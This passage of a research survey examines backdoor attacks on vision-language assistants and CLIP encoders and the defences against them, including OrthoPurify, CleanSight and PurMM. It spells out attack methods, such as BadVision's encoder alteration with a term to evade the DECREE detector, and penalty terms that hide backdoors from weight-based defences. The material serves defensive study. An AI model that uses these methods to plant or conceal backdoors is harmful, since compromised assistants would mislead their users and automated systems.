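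The number of directions to inspect, k, matters most. With k = 3, several attacks kept a high ASR, while k = 10 stopped every attack tested. The toy example shows how a small k can fail. If the ordinary weight change were 4 instead of 1, the largest direction would be the ordinary one. A defender who inspected only that direction would see that it closely matched clean training and leave the backdoor in place.

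The team advises starting at k = 10 and lowering k if clean performance drops. Lowering it could be risky, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when k has become too small. The tests poisoned at least 10% of the training data. A backdoor learned from fewer poisoned examples might occupy a direction outside the top ten, where the method could miss it.

### Attackers who know the method

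An attacker who controls training can try to hide the backdoor among the directions that clean training uses. Yang and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · ‖ΔW(I − V Vᵀ)‖²

The columns of V are the directions from a short clean run, so the penalty grows with the part of the update outside their span. The defender can respond by lowering the angle threshold. For BadNet on LLaVA captions, the ASRs were:

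| λ | No repair | Threshold 50° | Threshold 30° | Threshold 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 96.1% | 15.6% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 0.27 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

A small penalty was enough to defeat the default setting. A direction at 49° passes a 50° test even though 57% of its squared length lies outside the clean span, whereas a 20° test allows at most 12%. A stronger penalty broke the backdoor itself, but the drop from 93.8% to 5.5% is so abrupt that the boundary might differ in other training runs.

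The stricter threshold worked here with little loss of caption quality, but the team tested it against this attack only with BadNet on LLaVA captions. A defender would have to adopt it without knowing whether the attacker had used the penalty. The experiment also qualifies the claim that hijacking is a general property of backdoors. The large angles appear when attackers have no reason to avoid them, and a working backdoor can lie much closer to the clean directions. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which studies text-only models, similarly notes that weight-based defences can be brittle and that attackers can make a backdoor less visible in the weights.

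A second attack penalized the ten largest singular values to push the backdoor into directions that OrthoPurify does not inspect. ASR after the repair was at most 7.6%, but the repair deleted as many as 17 directions, up from 7, apparently out of 20 inspected across the projector's two layers. Clean CIDEr fell from 131.3 to 118.5 at the highest penalty.

### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of OrthoPurify by early December 2026. The closest independent support comes from studies of other models. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined 33 backdoored image classifiers whose triggers they knew. They averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean images, then removed that one direction r from the weights:

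W(new) = W − r rᵀW

Mean ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The main exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR100. This defense changes what a layer can write to its output, whereas OrthoPurify changes which inputs trigger the fine-tuned response. Both work, which supports the idea that a backdoor depends on few directions. However, the classifiers had no connector or language model.

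In work on text-only models, however, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that a backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing the backdoor without protecting these directions made the model more likely to give harmful answers, so their method protects four refusal directions. Yang and colleagues evaluated captions and answers to ordinary questions, which would not reveal this kind of damage.

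Fu and Gao (2026, *Suppression Is Not Erasure*) tested several related projection methods on text-only models with LoRA backdoors. In one small Qwen model, the main backdoor direction and the main clean direction shared about 55% of their energy on average, an angle of roughly 42°. Fu and Gao measured this angle from activations at the layers' outputs, so it is not the angle OrthoPurify uses, but it suggests that backdoor and clean directions may be harder to separate in a low-rank update. In Spark-X2.6-4B, deleting one direction per module left ASR at 100% for the trigger used in training, because the backdoor was spread across all eight LoRA channels.

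Fu and Gao also tested how easily a repaired model could relearn its backdoor. Their own one-direction repair had reduced ASR to zero in the Qwen model, but one pass over five poisoned examples restored it to 100%. A never-poisoned model given the same training was still at 0% after one pass and reached 100% after two, so the repaired weights had evidently kept some of the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues re-poisoned their OrthoPurify-repaired LLaVA models with 10 to 500 examples, although OrthoPurify has been listed among the defences that nobody had tested in this way. The attack success rate rose more slowly than in models repaired by pruning, some of which recovered a high rate with 50 examples. The team interprets this as evidence that an attacker must rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To establish that, they would also have to poison a clean projector with the same examples and show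 that it learns the backdoor just as slowly.

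## Altering only the vision encoder: BadVision and studies of CLIP

Most of the attacks so far left the encoder frozen, so the attacker had to work with whatever trace of the trigger the encoder already passed on. BadVision, one of the attacks in the OrthoPurify tests, alters only the encoder (Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*). The altered encoder encodes any picture containing the trigger almost as it would encode one particular picture chosen by the attacker. An assistant built on this encoder then describes the chosen picture, although its connector and language model are clean.

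This is strong evidence that an encoder can store a visual backdoor by itself. Other researchers have looked for the affected parts of CLIP, but mostly in image classifiers. Their findings may not apply to assistants such as LLaVA, which use different vectors from the same encoder.

### How BadVision alters the encoder

Training a good vision encoder is expensive, so developers usually download one and keep it frozen. A BadVision attacker takes a public encoder, alters it and publishes the result. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and some ordinary images, but doesn't need to know which assistants will use the altered encoder. Liu and Zhang used 5,000 images from PASCAL VOC, a public photo collection.

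The attack has two stages, and both rely on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let E be the original encoder and x* the target picture. In the first stage, the attacker leaves E unchanged and searches for a single noise pattern Δ that works on every image:

choose Δ to maximise the average of cos(E(x + Δ), E(x*)), changing no pixel by more than 8/255

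The limit of 8/255 of the brightness range makes the noise nearly invisible. In the second stage, the attacker fixes Δ and trains a copy of the encoder, E′, to maximise the average of three similarities with equal weight:

cos(E′(x + Δ), E(x*)) + cos(E′(x), E(x)) + cos(E′(x + δ), E(x + δ))

The first term makes triggered images look like the target to the rest of the model. The second keeps the encodings of clean images close to the originals, which preserves the model's performance on those images. The third hides the attack from DECREE, a detector that searches for small perturbations causing an encoder to give similar outputs for many different images. During training, the attacker repeatedly finds such a perturbation, δ, and trains E′ to respond to it as the original encoder would. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1. The altered CLIP encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as the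 clean encoder's 0.223.

The first stage reduces how much the weights have to change, because the noise already pushes the original encoder's output toward the target. Versions without this stage reached a similarity to the target of about 0.66, compared with 0.85 for the full method.

### Attack success and clean performance

Liu and Zhang altered two encoders: the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and the larger EVA ViT-G/14 of MiniGPT-4, an open assistant from 2023. They tested each encoder in the assistant that uses it, and counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main content of the target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet.

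They compared BadVision with two alternatives. One was optimised noise alone, with the encoder unchanged. The other was BadEncoder, an earlier attack designed for image classification, which uses a white square as its trigger. On COCO images the results were:

| Encoder and assistant | Attack | Triggered image's similarity to target | Clean image's similarity to its original encoding | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
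| CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 | Noise alone | 0.548 | unchanged encoder | 21% |
| | BadEncoder | 0.588 | 0.550 | 2% |
| | BadVision | 0.850 | 0.952 | 100% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | Noise alone | 0.542 | unchanged encoder | 3% |
| | BadEncoder | 0.722 | 0.878 | 99% |
| | BadVision | 0.759 | 0.881 | 99% |

Without any attack, the average similarity between an ordinary image and the target was 0.286 for CLIP and 0.506 for EVA. BadVision performed similarly on the four other image collections, with ASRs of 98 to 100%.

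The noise-only rows provide a baseline for locating the backdoor. Across the five collections, noise fooled LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder 25% of the time on average, and 53% of the time on VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people. No weights had changed, so these successes come from an ordinary weakness of CLIP rather than a stored backdoor. BadVision's trigger starts out as the same kind of noise and would probably also fool a clean CLIP encoder sometimes. The altered weights account for the rise to 100%, and for nearly all of the effect in MiniGPT-4.

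The BadEncoder result on CLIP shows that similarity to the target does not guarantee a successful attack. BadEncoder's triggered images were slightly closer to the target than images with noise alone, but its ASR was only 2%. The attack damaged the encoder so badly that LLaVA could no longer describe clean images either, and LLaVA's caption score fell from 91.2 to 3.5.

BadVision did much less damage. The supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* gives scores for eight benchmarks, including these:

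| Assistant and test | Original encoder | BadVision, clean images | BadVision, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE object questions | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO captions | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, VQAv2 questions | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, POPE object questions | 73.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 |

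Caption scores on clean images fell by four or five points, while LLaVA's question answering on clean images barely changed. Its score of 35.1 on questions about triggered images overstates how well it saw the real picture, because more than a third of the questions in the two sets had yes-or-no answers, and LLaVA got 54% of those right, close to chance. It got only about 15% of the open questions right.

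MiniGPT-4's question-answering scores are weak evidence about the attack, because the model answered so few questions correctly to begin with. Its POPE score is also hard to interpret. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture. The correct answer is yes half the time, so a model that always answers yes gets an F1 score of about 67. The score of 59.6 on triggered images could therefore come largely from a tendency to answer yes.

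### Why a clean connector and language model repeat the error

With C for the connector and L for the language model, LLaVA's answer to question q is L(C(E(x)), q). BadVision makes the triggered image's vectors resemble those of the target picture, so

E′(x + Δ) ≈ E(x*)  implies  L(C(E′(x + Δ)), q) ≈ L(C(E(x*)), q)

for every question q. The connector and language model have no other view of the picture against which to check these vectors. The better they are at describing what the encoder reports, the more reliably they will describe the wrong picture.

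The approximation is fairly loose. A similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32°, compared with 73° between an ordinary image and the target. LLaVA still mentioned the target's main content in every caption, so errors of this size evidently don't prevent it from identifying that content. But the caption score measures only the main content, so finer details of the target may be lost without lowering the score.

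In an untargeted version of the attack, Liu and Zhang trained the encoder to push each triggered image's encoding away from the clean one without pulling it toward a target. LLaVA's COCO caption score fell from 91.2 to 2.4, about as low as with the targeted attack, but the captions were often meaningless, such as "A poster for this image." When the targeted attack used the Mona Lisa as its target, LLaVA wrote fluent descriptions of a painting of a smiling woman. So the coherence of the false description comes from the target's features and the language model's normal abilities, and the attacker doesn't have to write the description.

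BadVision changes only the weights of the vision encoder, which also recognises the trigger. The language model still produces the output, but it works as it was trained to, just as it does when describing any other image. A backdoored connector, by contrast, causes the language model to produce text that the image does not warrant.

### Seeing the wrong thing compared with saying a fixed phrase

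BadVision's answers fit the user's question and stay consistent over a conversation, so they are harder to notice than a fixed, unrelated target sentence such as "you have been hacked lol". In one example with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the real picture showed vehicles waiting at a red light and the target picture showed an open, tree-lined road. When asked whether it could keep its speed, the model said no with the clean encoder. With the altered encoder, it said yes and explained that the road looked suitable for driving. Someone looking at the real picture would notice the mistake, but an automated system might act on it.

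The attacker gives up some control in exchange. BadVision can produce only answers that an unaltered assistant would give about some picture, so it can't, for instance, add an advert to a correct caption. The attacker also can't target only one question, because the encoder processes the image before the question has any influence.

Encoder weights can also hold other kinds of backdoor. *BackdoorVLM*, for example, implants a refusal backdoor by altering only the encoder, but it trains the encoder on the language model's answers. The encoder therefore presumably learned features that make that particular connector and language model refuse. Those features might not trigger a refusal in another assistant, whereas BadVision should work against any assistant that can describe the target picture.

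### Evidence that other assistants inherit the backdoor

The LLaVA-1.5-7B result already tests whether LLaVA inherits the backdoor from its encoder, since none of the training losses involve LLaVA's connector or language model. Liu and Zhang also put the altered CLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has a different projector and a larger language backbone, without further backdoor training. On 2,000 COCO images, ASR was 100% with no false alarms.

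By comparison, a version of ImgTrojan that they adapted to use a patch trigger had to be trained separately on each model. It reached 86.3% on the 7B model and 65.7% on the 13B model. (This version trained the projector and language model on one repeated trigger, so it does not bear on whether a projector can memorise individual photographs.)

Liu and Zhang did not test one altered encoder in two unrelated assistants. Both LLaVA models come from the same family and were designed for the same encoder. MiniGPT-4 is a different kind of assistant, but they altered a different encoder for it. Still, the mechanism gives little reason to expect the attack to fail when unrelated assistants share an altered encoder.

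The backdoor should also survive if a developer trains a new connector on top of the altered encoder, which is a harder case than replacing the encoder in a finished model. The second training term keeps the target picture's encoding close to the original, so E′(x*) ≈ E(x*) ≈ E′(x + Δ). If a new connector learns to process pictures of cats on carpets, it will process triggered images in the same way, even if the developer's training data doesn't contain the trigger.

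### Fine-tuning the altered encoder on clean images

Some developers do train the encoder further. To test whether this removes the backdoor, Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder for three passes over 30,000 clean images from Flickr. The results, from the same supplement, were:

| Test images | Similarity to target, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.850 → 0.788 | 100% → 94.7% |
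| GQA | 0.850 → 0.789 | 100% → 94.0% |
| VQAv2 | 0.851 → 0.789 | 100% → 93.8% |

It makes sense that the attack weakened only slightly, because the new training data contained no triggered images. Nothing in the data directly penalised the encoder for confusing such an image with the target, so the backdoor could fade only as a side effect of other changes. Those side effects were evidently not enough to remove it, although OrthoPurify later removed most of a BadVision backdoor by deleting selected weight directions.

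This was a single fine-tuning recipe. A higher learning rate or longer training might weaken the backdoor more, but it might also reduce clean utility, which the fine-tuning results don't include. Liu and Zhang also point out that images often change as they circulate online, which may destroy the faint noise that activates the backdoor.

### Splitting CLIP's image representation into contributions

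BadVision shows that the encoder can hold a backdoor, but not which parts of the encoder are responsible. The main method for finding those parts comes from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), which uses the fact that a vision transformer's output is a sum of contributions from its parts.

CLIP's encoder processes the patch vectors together with one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole picture. Each layer has several attention heads and an MLP. Every head and MLP adds something to the class token, and nothing overwrites what is already there. At the end, a matrix P converts the class token into the vector that CLIP compares with text. Ignoring a normalisation step, this gives

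image representation = P·(initial class token) + sum over all heads of P·(head's addition) + sum over all MLPs of P·(MLP's addition)

The similarity between this representation and a text vector t is also a sum, up to scaling, so each head and MLP contributes a share of the score. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 0.10 for the text "an aeroplane" without a trigger and 0.26 with one. If the total share of the last layer's heads rises from 0.02 to 0.17, they account for 0.15 of the 0.16 increase, so the backdoor's effect enters the representation mainly through these heads.

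Researchers can also divide an attention head's contribution by image patch, because the head computes a weighted sum of information from all the patches. They can then check whether the head's share of the aeroplane score comes from the patches that contain the trigger.

Gandelsman and colleagues first applied the method to clean models. When they replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages over many images, a ViT-L/14 model's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also had little effect, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically. So in a clean CLIP model, a few late attention layers supply most of the information that distinguishes one image from another.

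Many of the late heads specialise. To label them, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TEXTSPAN, that finds the text descriptions that account for most of the variation in a head's output. In ViT-L/14, one head in layer 22 had descriptions of colours, another in the same layer had shapes, and a head in layer 23 had numbers of people or objects. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 23, so layer 23 is the last.)

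The decomposition counts only direct contributions. If an MLP in an early layer detects the trigger and a late head writes the target class into the class token in response, the decomposition attributes the whole effect to the late head. It therefore locates the parts that write the target class into the representation, which may not be the parts that recognise the trigger or the parts whose weights changed most.

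### Patches affect heads and global noise affects MLPs

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, applied this decomposition to backdoored CLIP models and found that the affected parts depend on the trigger. Local patches mainly affected attention heads, concentrated in the last layer. Perturbations spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs, scattered over several late layers.

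This is probably because attention heads select among patches. When a trigger occupies one small area, a head can copy it into the class token by giving that area a large weight. Noise that covers the whole image has no such area to select, so an MLP, which transforms what the class token already contains, may be better able to turn the noise into a target.

The MLP result is the more surprising of the two, because the backdoor works mainly through layers that normally contribute little directly to a clean CLIP model's representation. Late attention layers produce most of that representation, so almost any attack that changes the model's answer could be expected to show up there.

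He and colleagues also found that some heads in the last layer kept their usual roles, such as representing colour or location, despite the attacks. This allows a targeted repair, so they built defences that identify affected heads while the model is running, then either correct those heads' contributions or reject images that affect too many heads. The defences were effective in their experiments, which is better evidence that the heads matter than the decomposition alone, since it involves an intervention.

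### Changed concepts in individual heads

A smaller study offers a closer look at single heads. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² Attack*, fine-tuned two image classifiers based on CLIP ViT-L/14. They trained one on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the other on a version poisoned with the BadNet patch trigger. Then they used TEXTSPAN to list the five leading concepts of several heads, on images with and without the trigger. Counting the concepts that appear in both lists gives:

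| Attention head | Shared concepts after clean training | Shared concepts after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 22, head 8 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The cleanly trained model is the control that the *ProjLens* probe lacked. Adding the patch barely changed what the clean model's heads represented, so the large changes in the poisoned model must come from the poisoned training, not just from the patch being visible. In the poisoned model's last layer, the trigger replaced all of head 1's leading concepts but none of head 6's, which fits the finding that a patch backdoor affects only some heads.

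Hu and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly changes deep layers. Their evidence is thin because they list only four of the encoder's 384 heads, all from layers 20 to 23. Earlier layers might also have changed. The concept names are just the closest matches from a fixed vocabulary, so they shouldn't be taken literally. They include "bedclothes" and "exhaust hood", which are not subjects of CIFAR-10.

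*DetectViT* (2026), a detection method for vision transformers in general, distinguishes attacks that take over all the attention heads from those that take over only some. It measures how strongly the class token attends to each patch in each head. When a trigger takes over every head, their attention overlaps more than usual, but when it takes over only a few, some heads concentrate on a small area much more than others do. A detector that relied on just one of these patterns could miss the other kind of attack.

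### Why results from CLIP classifiers need not carry over to assistants

A backdoor that works in a CLIP classifier may fail in an assistant that uses the same encoder, and the affected parts may differ. A classifier uses a single vector, the class token after the last layer. LLaVA discards the class token and uses the 576 patch vectors from the next-to-last layer, about 590,000 numbers in all.

LLaVA never uses the output of CLIP's last layer, so what the attention heads linked to patch backdoors add to the class token cannot reach its language model. A patch backdoor could still work in LLaVA if poisoned training also changed the patch vectors in earlier layers. Decomposing the class token cannot show whether it did, so testing this would require repeating the analysis on the vectors that LLaVA receives.

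Liu and Zhang found that poisoning CLIP had little effect on the encodings in one case. They planted two existing data-poisoning attacks in smaller CLIP encoders and measured the similarity between the encodings of triggered images and a target picture. The similarity rose from 0.232 to at most 0.265 with ViT-B/32, and from about 0.12 to at most 0.13 with ViT-B/16. They infer that such attacks cannot control an assistant's description. But those attacks target a class, and CLIP can classify an image as a banana without encoding it like any particular photograph of one. The test shows that the attacks cannot reproduce a chosen picture, but not whether they could make an assistant name the wrong object.

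BadEncoder is a clearer example of a result that did not transfer. It had an ASR of only 2% in LLaVA but was almost perfect in *Beyond Native Success*, an audit by Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026). They reproduced five CLIP backdoors in a ViT-B/32 model and tested whether each remained dangerous when someone reused the model for another purpose. The two BadEncoder results come from different CLIP encoders and separate implementations, so the type of application may not be the only cause of the gap.

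In the audit, three of the five attacks, including BadEncoder, had success rates near 100% when a new classifier used the poisoned encoder's frozen image features. Their success rate was 0.01% in image-text retrieval, which ranks candidates by how well a picture and a text match. An attack's success rate on one task, even the task it was designed for, therefore does not show how dangerous the model is in other uses.

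Xiang and colleagues then located these backdoors by swapping CLIP's encoders. With a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, the same three attacks still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. The opposite combination gave about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The poisoned image encoder was thus both sufficient and necessary, so an assistant that reuses CLIP's image encoder also takes the part that contains the backdoor. Another attack, one of two called BadCLIP, needed both a learned prompt and the trigger in CLIP's own classification task. Removing either one reduced its success rate from 100% to about 10%, but it too succeeded fully when a new classifier used the image features.

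They also built their own attack, BadTextTower, which alters only CLIP's text encoder. Its trigger is a string in the text, and it had a 99.1% success rate at making CLIP treat one class name as another. The rate was 0.2% when only the image encoder was used. LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder, so this backdoor should disappear when someone builds a LLaVA-style assistant from the poisoned model.

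The frozen-feature test resembles building an assistant, since both involve training a new component on the output of a fixed encoder. But the test is much easier for an attacker, who has to change only one of ten labels. Xiang and colleagues did not test assistants, and their main experiments used CIFAR-10 and one small encoder.

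## What the language model does when the trigger arrives

When BadVision alters the encoder, the language backbone processes the false visual information normally. When the projector is backdoored instead, the backbone abandons or interrupts its answer to write the attacker's text, even though its own weights are unchanged. The shifts in the visual tokens that *ProjLens* measured can cause this only through operations the backbone already performs. Of these, researchers have mostly studied attention, which lets each token collect information from the tokens before it.

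In one study, triggered images drew more attention than clean ones, and blocking the tokens with the most attention usually stopped the attack. This defense was less reliable against attacks that leave most of the answer intact.

### How a frozen model's attention can change

An attention head gives each available token a weight:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)],  with sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

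The backbone computes the vector q from the token it is processing and the vector kⱼ from token j. Both vectors have d entries. The head then takes information from each token in proportion to that token's weight.

A poisoned projector supplies the visual tokens that go into the matrices that produce q and k, but it can't alter the matrices themselves. Suppose the input has 576 visual tokens and 44 text tokens, all with a score of 0, so that each receives 0.16% of the attention. If the projector changes one visual token so that its score becomes 6, that token receives 39%. The weights sum to 1, so the text's share falls from 7.1% to 4.3%, although the text hasn't changed.

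### Where the attention goes

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, looked for such a change in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained only the projector, on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. At the point where the model is about to generate a word, they computed a ratio for each attention head:

S = attention to all visual tokens / attention to all question tokens

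In the middle layers, visual tokens normally receive much less attention than text. When the image contained a trigger, they received more attention than text. When the trigger was a patch, the visual tokens with the most attention were the ones at its location. The team calls this "attention stealing".

Their defence, CleanSight, records S for every head in layers 10, 11 and 12. It flags an image if these values are unusually far from their averages over 200 clean images. The team chose those layers because earlier research on LLaVA found that visual information starts to influence the text tokens at around layer 10. S distinguished triggered images from clean ones almost perfectly in layers 10 to 24, provided the heads were kept separate.

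Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PurMM*, describe a similar effect but deeper in the model. They planted their backdoors with LoRA, which in LLaVA's usual recipe also changes the language backbone. The trigger was a centred black square one sixteenth as wide as the image. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and mapped how much each visual token received. The maps for clean and triggered images looked alike in the shallow layers, but in the deeper layers attention to the triggered image concentrated on the square. They suggest that the model still works on clean images because its early layers extract visual features as before.

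Averaging over heads may explain part of the disagreement about depth. If one head out of 32 raises its share of attention to the image from 10% to 90%, the average rises by only 2.5 percentage points, which is hard to see on an attention map. Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio was less reliable when they averaged it over heads. But the two teams trained different parts of the model, so the backdoors themselves may also work at different depths.

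A third defence, BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"), measures how concentrated the attention is. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, report that triggers pull attention onto regions with no meaningful content, which they call "attention collapse". They detect it through entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

entropy = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

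Attention spread evenly over 576 visual tokens has an entropy of 6.36, compared with 1.39 when it is divided equally among four. BYE uses these attention patterns to filter poisoned examples out of the training data, so it doesn't test whether changing a trained model's attention disables its backdoor.

A trigger that covers the whole picture could draw attention away from the question without concentrating it anywhere, so the total share of attention on the image is a different signature from its concentration. *TCAP* (2026), a later defence, measures how attention is divided among the system instructions, the image and the question. It describes an imbalance among the three as a "universal backdoor fingerprint" that appears whatever form the trigger takes.

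These findings are not fully independent, because Rong is an author of both BYE and *PurMM*. Attention maps are also weak evidence by themselves. A conspicuous patch might attract attention even in a clean model, so researchers should run the same triggered images through a model without a backdoor. A head can also give a token a large weight but gather little from it, because the result also depends on the token's content. Interventions can determine whether the attention matters.

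### Blocking attention to the image

In one intervention, Zhang and colleagues left the image unchanged and gradually evened out the attention over its visual tokens. ASR fell quickly, and the backdoor stopped working once the attention was completely even. Distorting the pixels instead barely reduced ASR.

CleanSight makes a more selective change. When it flags an image, it finds every visual token whose attention weight exceeds a threshold in at least one head, and blocks attention to those tokens in all later layers. In tests of six attacks on four datasets, ASR was above 92% in all 24 cases before the defence and at most 4.7% after it. On VQAv2, the defence reduced it to zero for five attacks and 3.1% for TrojVLM.

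As a control, the team blocked a random 90% of the visual tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% for BadNet and Blended and at 98.8% for ISSBA, so a backdoor can still work when most of the visual tokens are blocked.

The BadNet result is surprising because the trigger, a 30-pixel patch in the corner, overlaps only about nine of LLaVA's 576 image patches. Random blocking would remove all nine tokens in about 39% of images (0.9⁹), so ASR should have dropped to around 61% if the backdoor depended on them alone. Other visual tokens must therefore carry some trace of the trigger. The encoder mixes information between patches, and the language backbone can spread it further. LLaVA passes the patches to the backbone row by row from the top left, so nearly all the other visual tokens come after the trigger and can receive information from it in the early layers.

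CleanSight may succeed because it removes much more than the trigger. Its default threshold is an attention weight of 0.0001, and a head that spreads only 6% of its attention evenly over the image puts all 576 tokens above that. Pruning every image instead of only the flagged ones lowered the BadNet model's accuracy on clean images from 62.6% to 52.5%, which also suggests heavy pruning. ASR was also close to zero at a threshold ten times higher, which probably blocks fewer tokens, but the number of blocked tokens would be more informative. The experiment is good evidence that the backdoor needs the later layers to read the image, but weaker evidence that only the few tokens at the trigger matter.

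*PurMM* provides better evidence on that point because it removes tokens before the language backbone can spread their information. It first runs the model normally and groups the visual tokens by how much attention they receive in each layer. It treats the highest group in each layer as suspicious, but keeps only suspects close to those found in the second half of the network. It then sets these tokens to zero and runs the model again. The ASRs were:

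| Model and dataset | No tokens removed | Random 20% removed | High-attention tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, IconQA | 84.4% | 83.1% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Flickr30k | 83.0% | 77.8% | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, ScienceQA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 8.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, IconQA | 93.1% | 92.2% | 31.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, Flickr30k | 85.5% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

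On Flickr30k, the defence raised LLaVA's caption score for triggered images from 11.2 to 65.4, almost the same as its score of 66.2 on clean images under the same defence. So in these LLaVA models, the backdoor needed a limited set of tokens, and the image remained usable without them. The results for InternVL are less clear, since more than a quarter of the attacks on two datasets still worked.

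A similar intervention works in models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* that hiding certain visual tokens can neutralise backdoors in these models.

### When the target output takes over

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the model's next-word prediction through the layers, comparing the probability of the correct answer, "Yes", with that of "You", the first word of the target phrase. On clean images, "Yes" gained steadily from layer 11 onwards. On triggered images, its lead over "You" gradually reversed between layers 24 and 32.

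The attention changes by layer 10, but the target word becomes more likely than the correct one much later. This suggests that the middle layers collect the trigger's information and the late layers turn it into words. However, the logit lens can make the model's choice of the target appear later than it is. The lens decodes each intermediate vector as if it were the final one, so an earlier layer may already have determined the target in a form that the lens can't decode.

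With CleanSight on, the curve for triggered images followed the clean one, apart from a small dip around layers 28 and 29. The late reversal therefore depends on information the model reads from the image after layer 12.

### Why TrojVLM is harder to stop

Yang and colleagues later ran both defences on the same backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B models, using the official code and 512 COCO images. Both defences reduced BadNet's ASR to 0%, but TrojVLM's ASR was still 11.7% with CleanSight and 50.0% with PurMM.

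Three of these researchers had also worked on CleanSight, so they are unlikely to have run it incorrectly, although they were presenting OrthoPurify as a better alternative. The CleanSight paper reported 0% for TrojVLM on COCO. One difference is that its training data were 50% poisoned, compared with 10% in the later test. Heavier poisoning might change attention more obviously, but nobody has tested this for TrojVLM.

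Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two attacks to their targets. BadNet replaces the whole answer, while TrojVLM inserts a phrase at a random position in an otherwise normal caption. Under TrojVLM, the model still has to describe the picture, so its attention should look more normal. Timing could also matter, because an attack that replaces the answer must take effect at the first word, but an inserted phrase may come later and be missed by a detector that checks attention only at the start.

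Insertion can't be the whole explanation, because VLOOD also inserts its phrase into the answer, and CleanSight stopped VLOOD almost completely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TrojVLM's additional training loss, which preserves the meaning of the caption, keeps the shift in attention small. But VLOOD has a loss with a similar purpose. A simple test would be to train TrojVLM with and without its additional loss and compare the attention.

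Attention is therefore useful for detecting backdoors that make the model ignore its task, but not backdoors in general. BadVision is likely even harder to detect this way than TrojVLM, because the language model attends to the features of a false picture as it would to those of a real one, so its attention may look normal. None of the CleanSight or *PurMM* tests described here included BadVision.

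Attackers might also try to hide the signature. The supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* tests three penalties that an attacker could add to the training loss. One lowers the ratio S on triggered images, another brings CleanSight's detection score into the normal range, and the last evens out the attention over visual tokens. CleanSight still detected at least 92% of triggered images and reduced ASR to at most 7.4%.

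The team concludes that a backdoor can't work without redirecting attention. That conclusion is too strong. The penalties failed to make the attention look normal, but a heavier penalty might do better. In addition, the attacker in the main experiments can train only the projector, so they can influence attention only through the visual tokens. An attacker who can train the language backbone has more ways to disguise the redirected attention.

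The signature does not depend on heavy poisoning, at least for simpler attacks. With 1% of the 3,000 training examples poisoned, ASR fell from 100% to 0% for BadNet and from 87.5% to 2.7% for Blended. In these runs, 30 poisoned images were enough to teach a projector a patch trigger, so ImgTrojan's 1% poisoning rate can't by itself explain why its projector-only attack did so badly.

### When the question stops mattering

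If the trigger draws attention away from the question, changing the question should have little effect on the answer. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* by replacing every token of the question with a random one and keeping the image the same.

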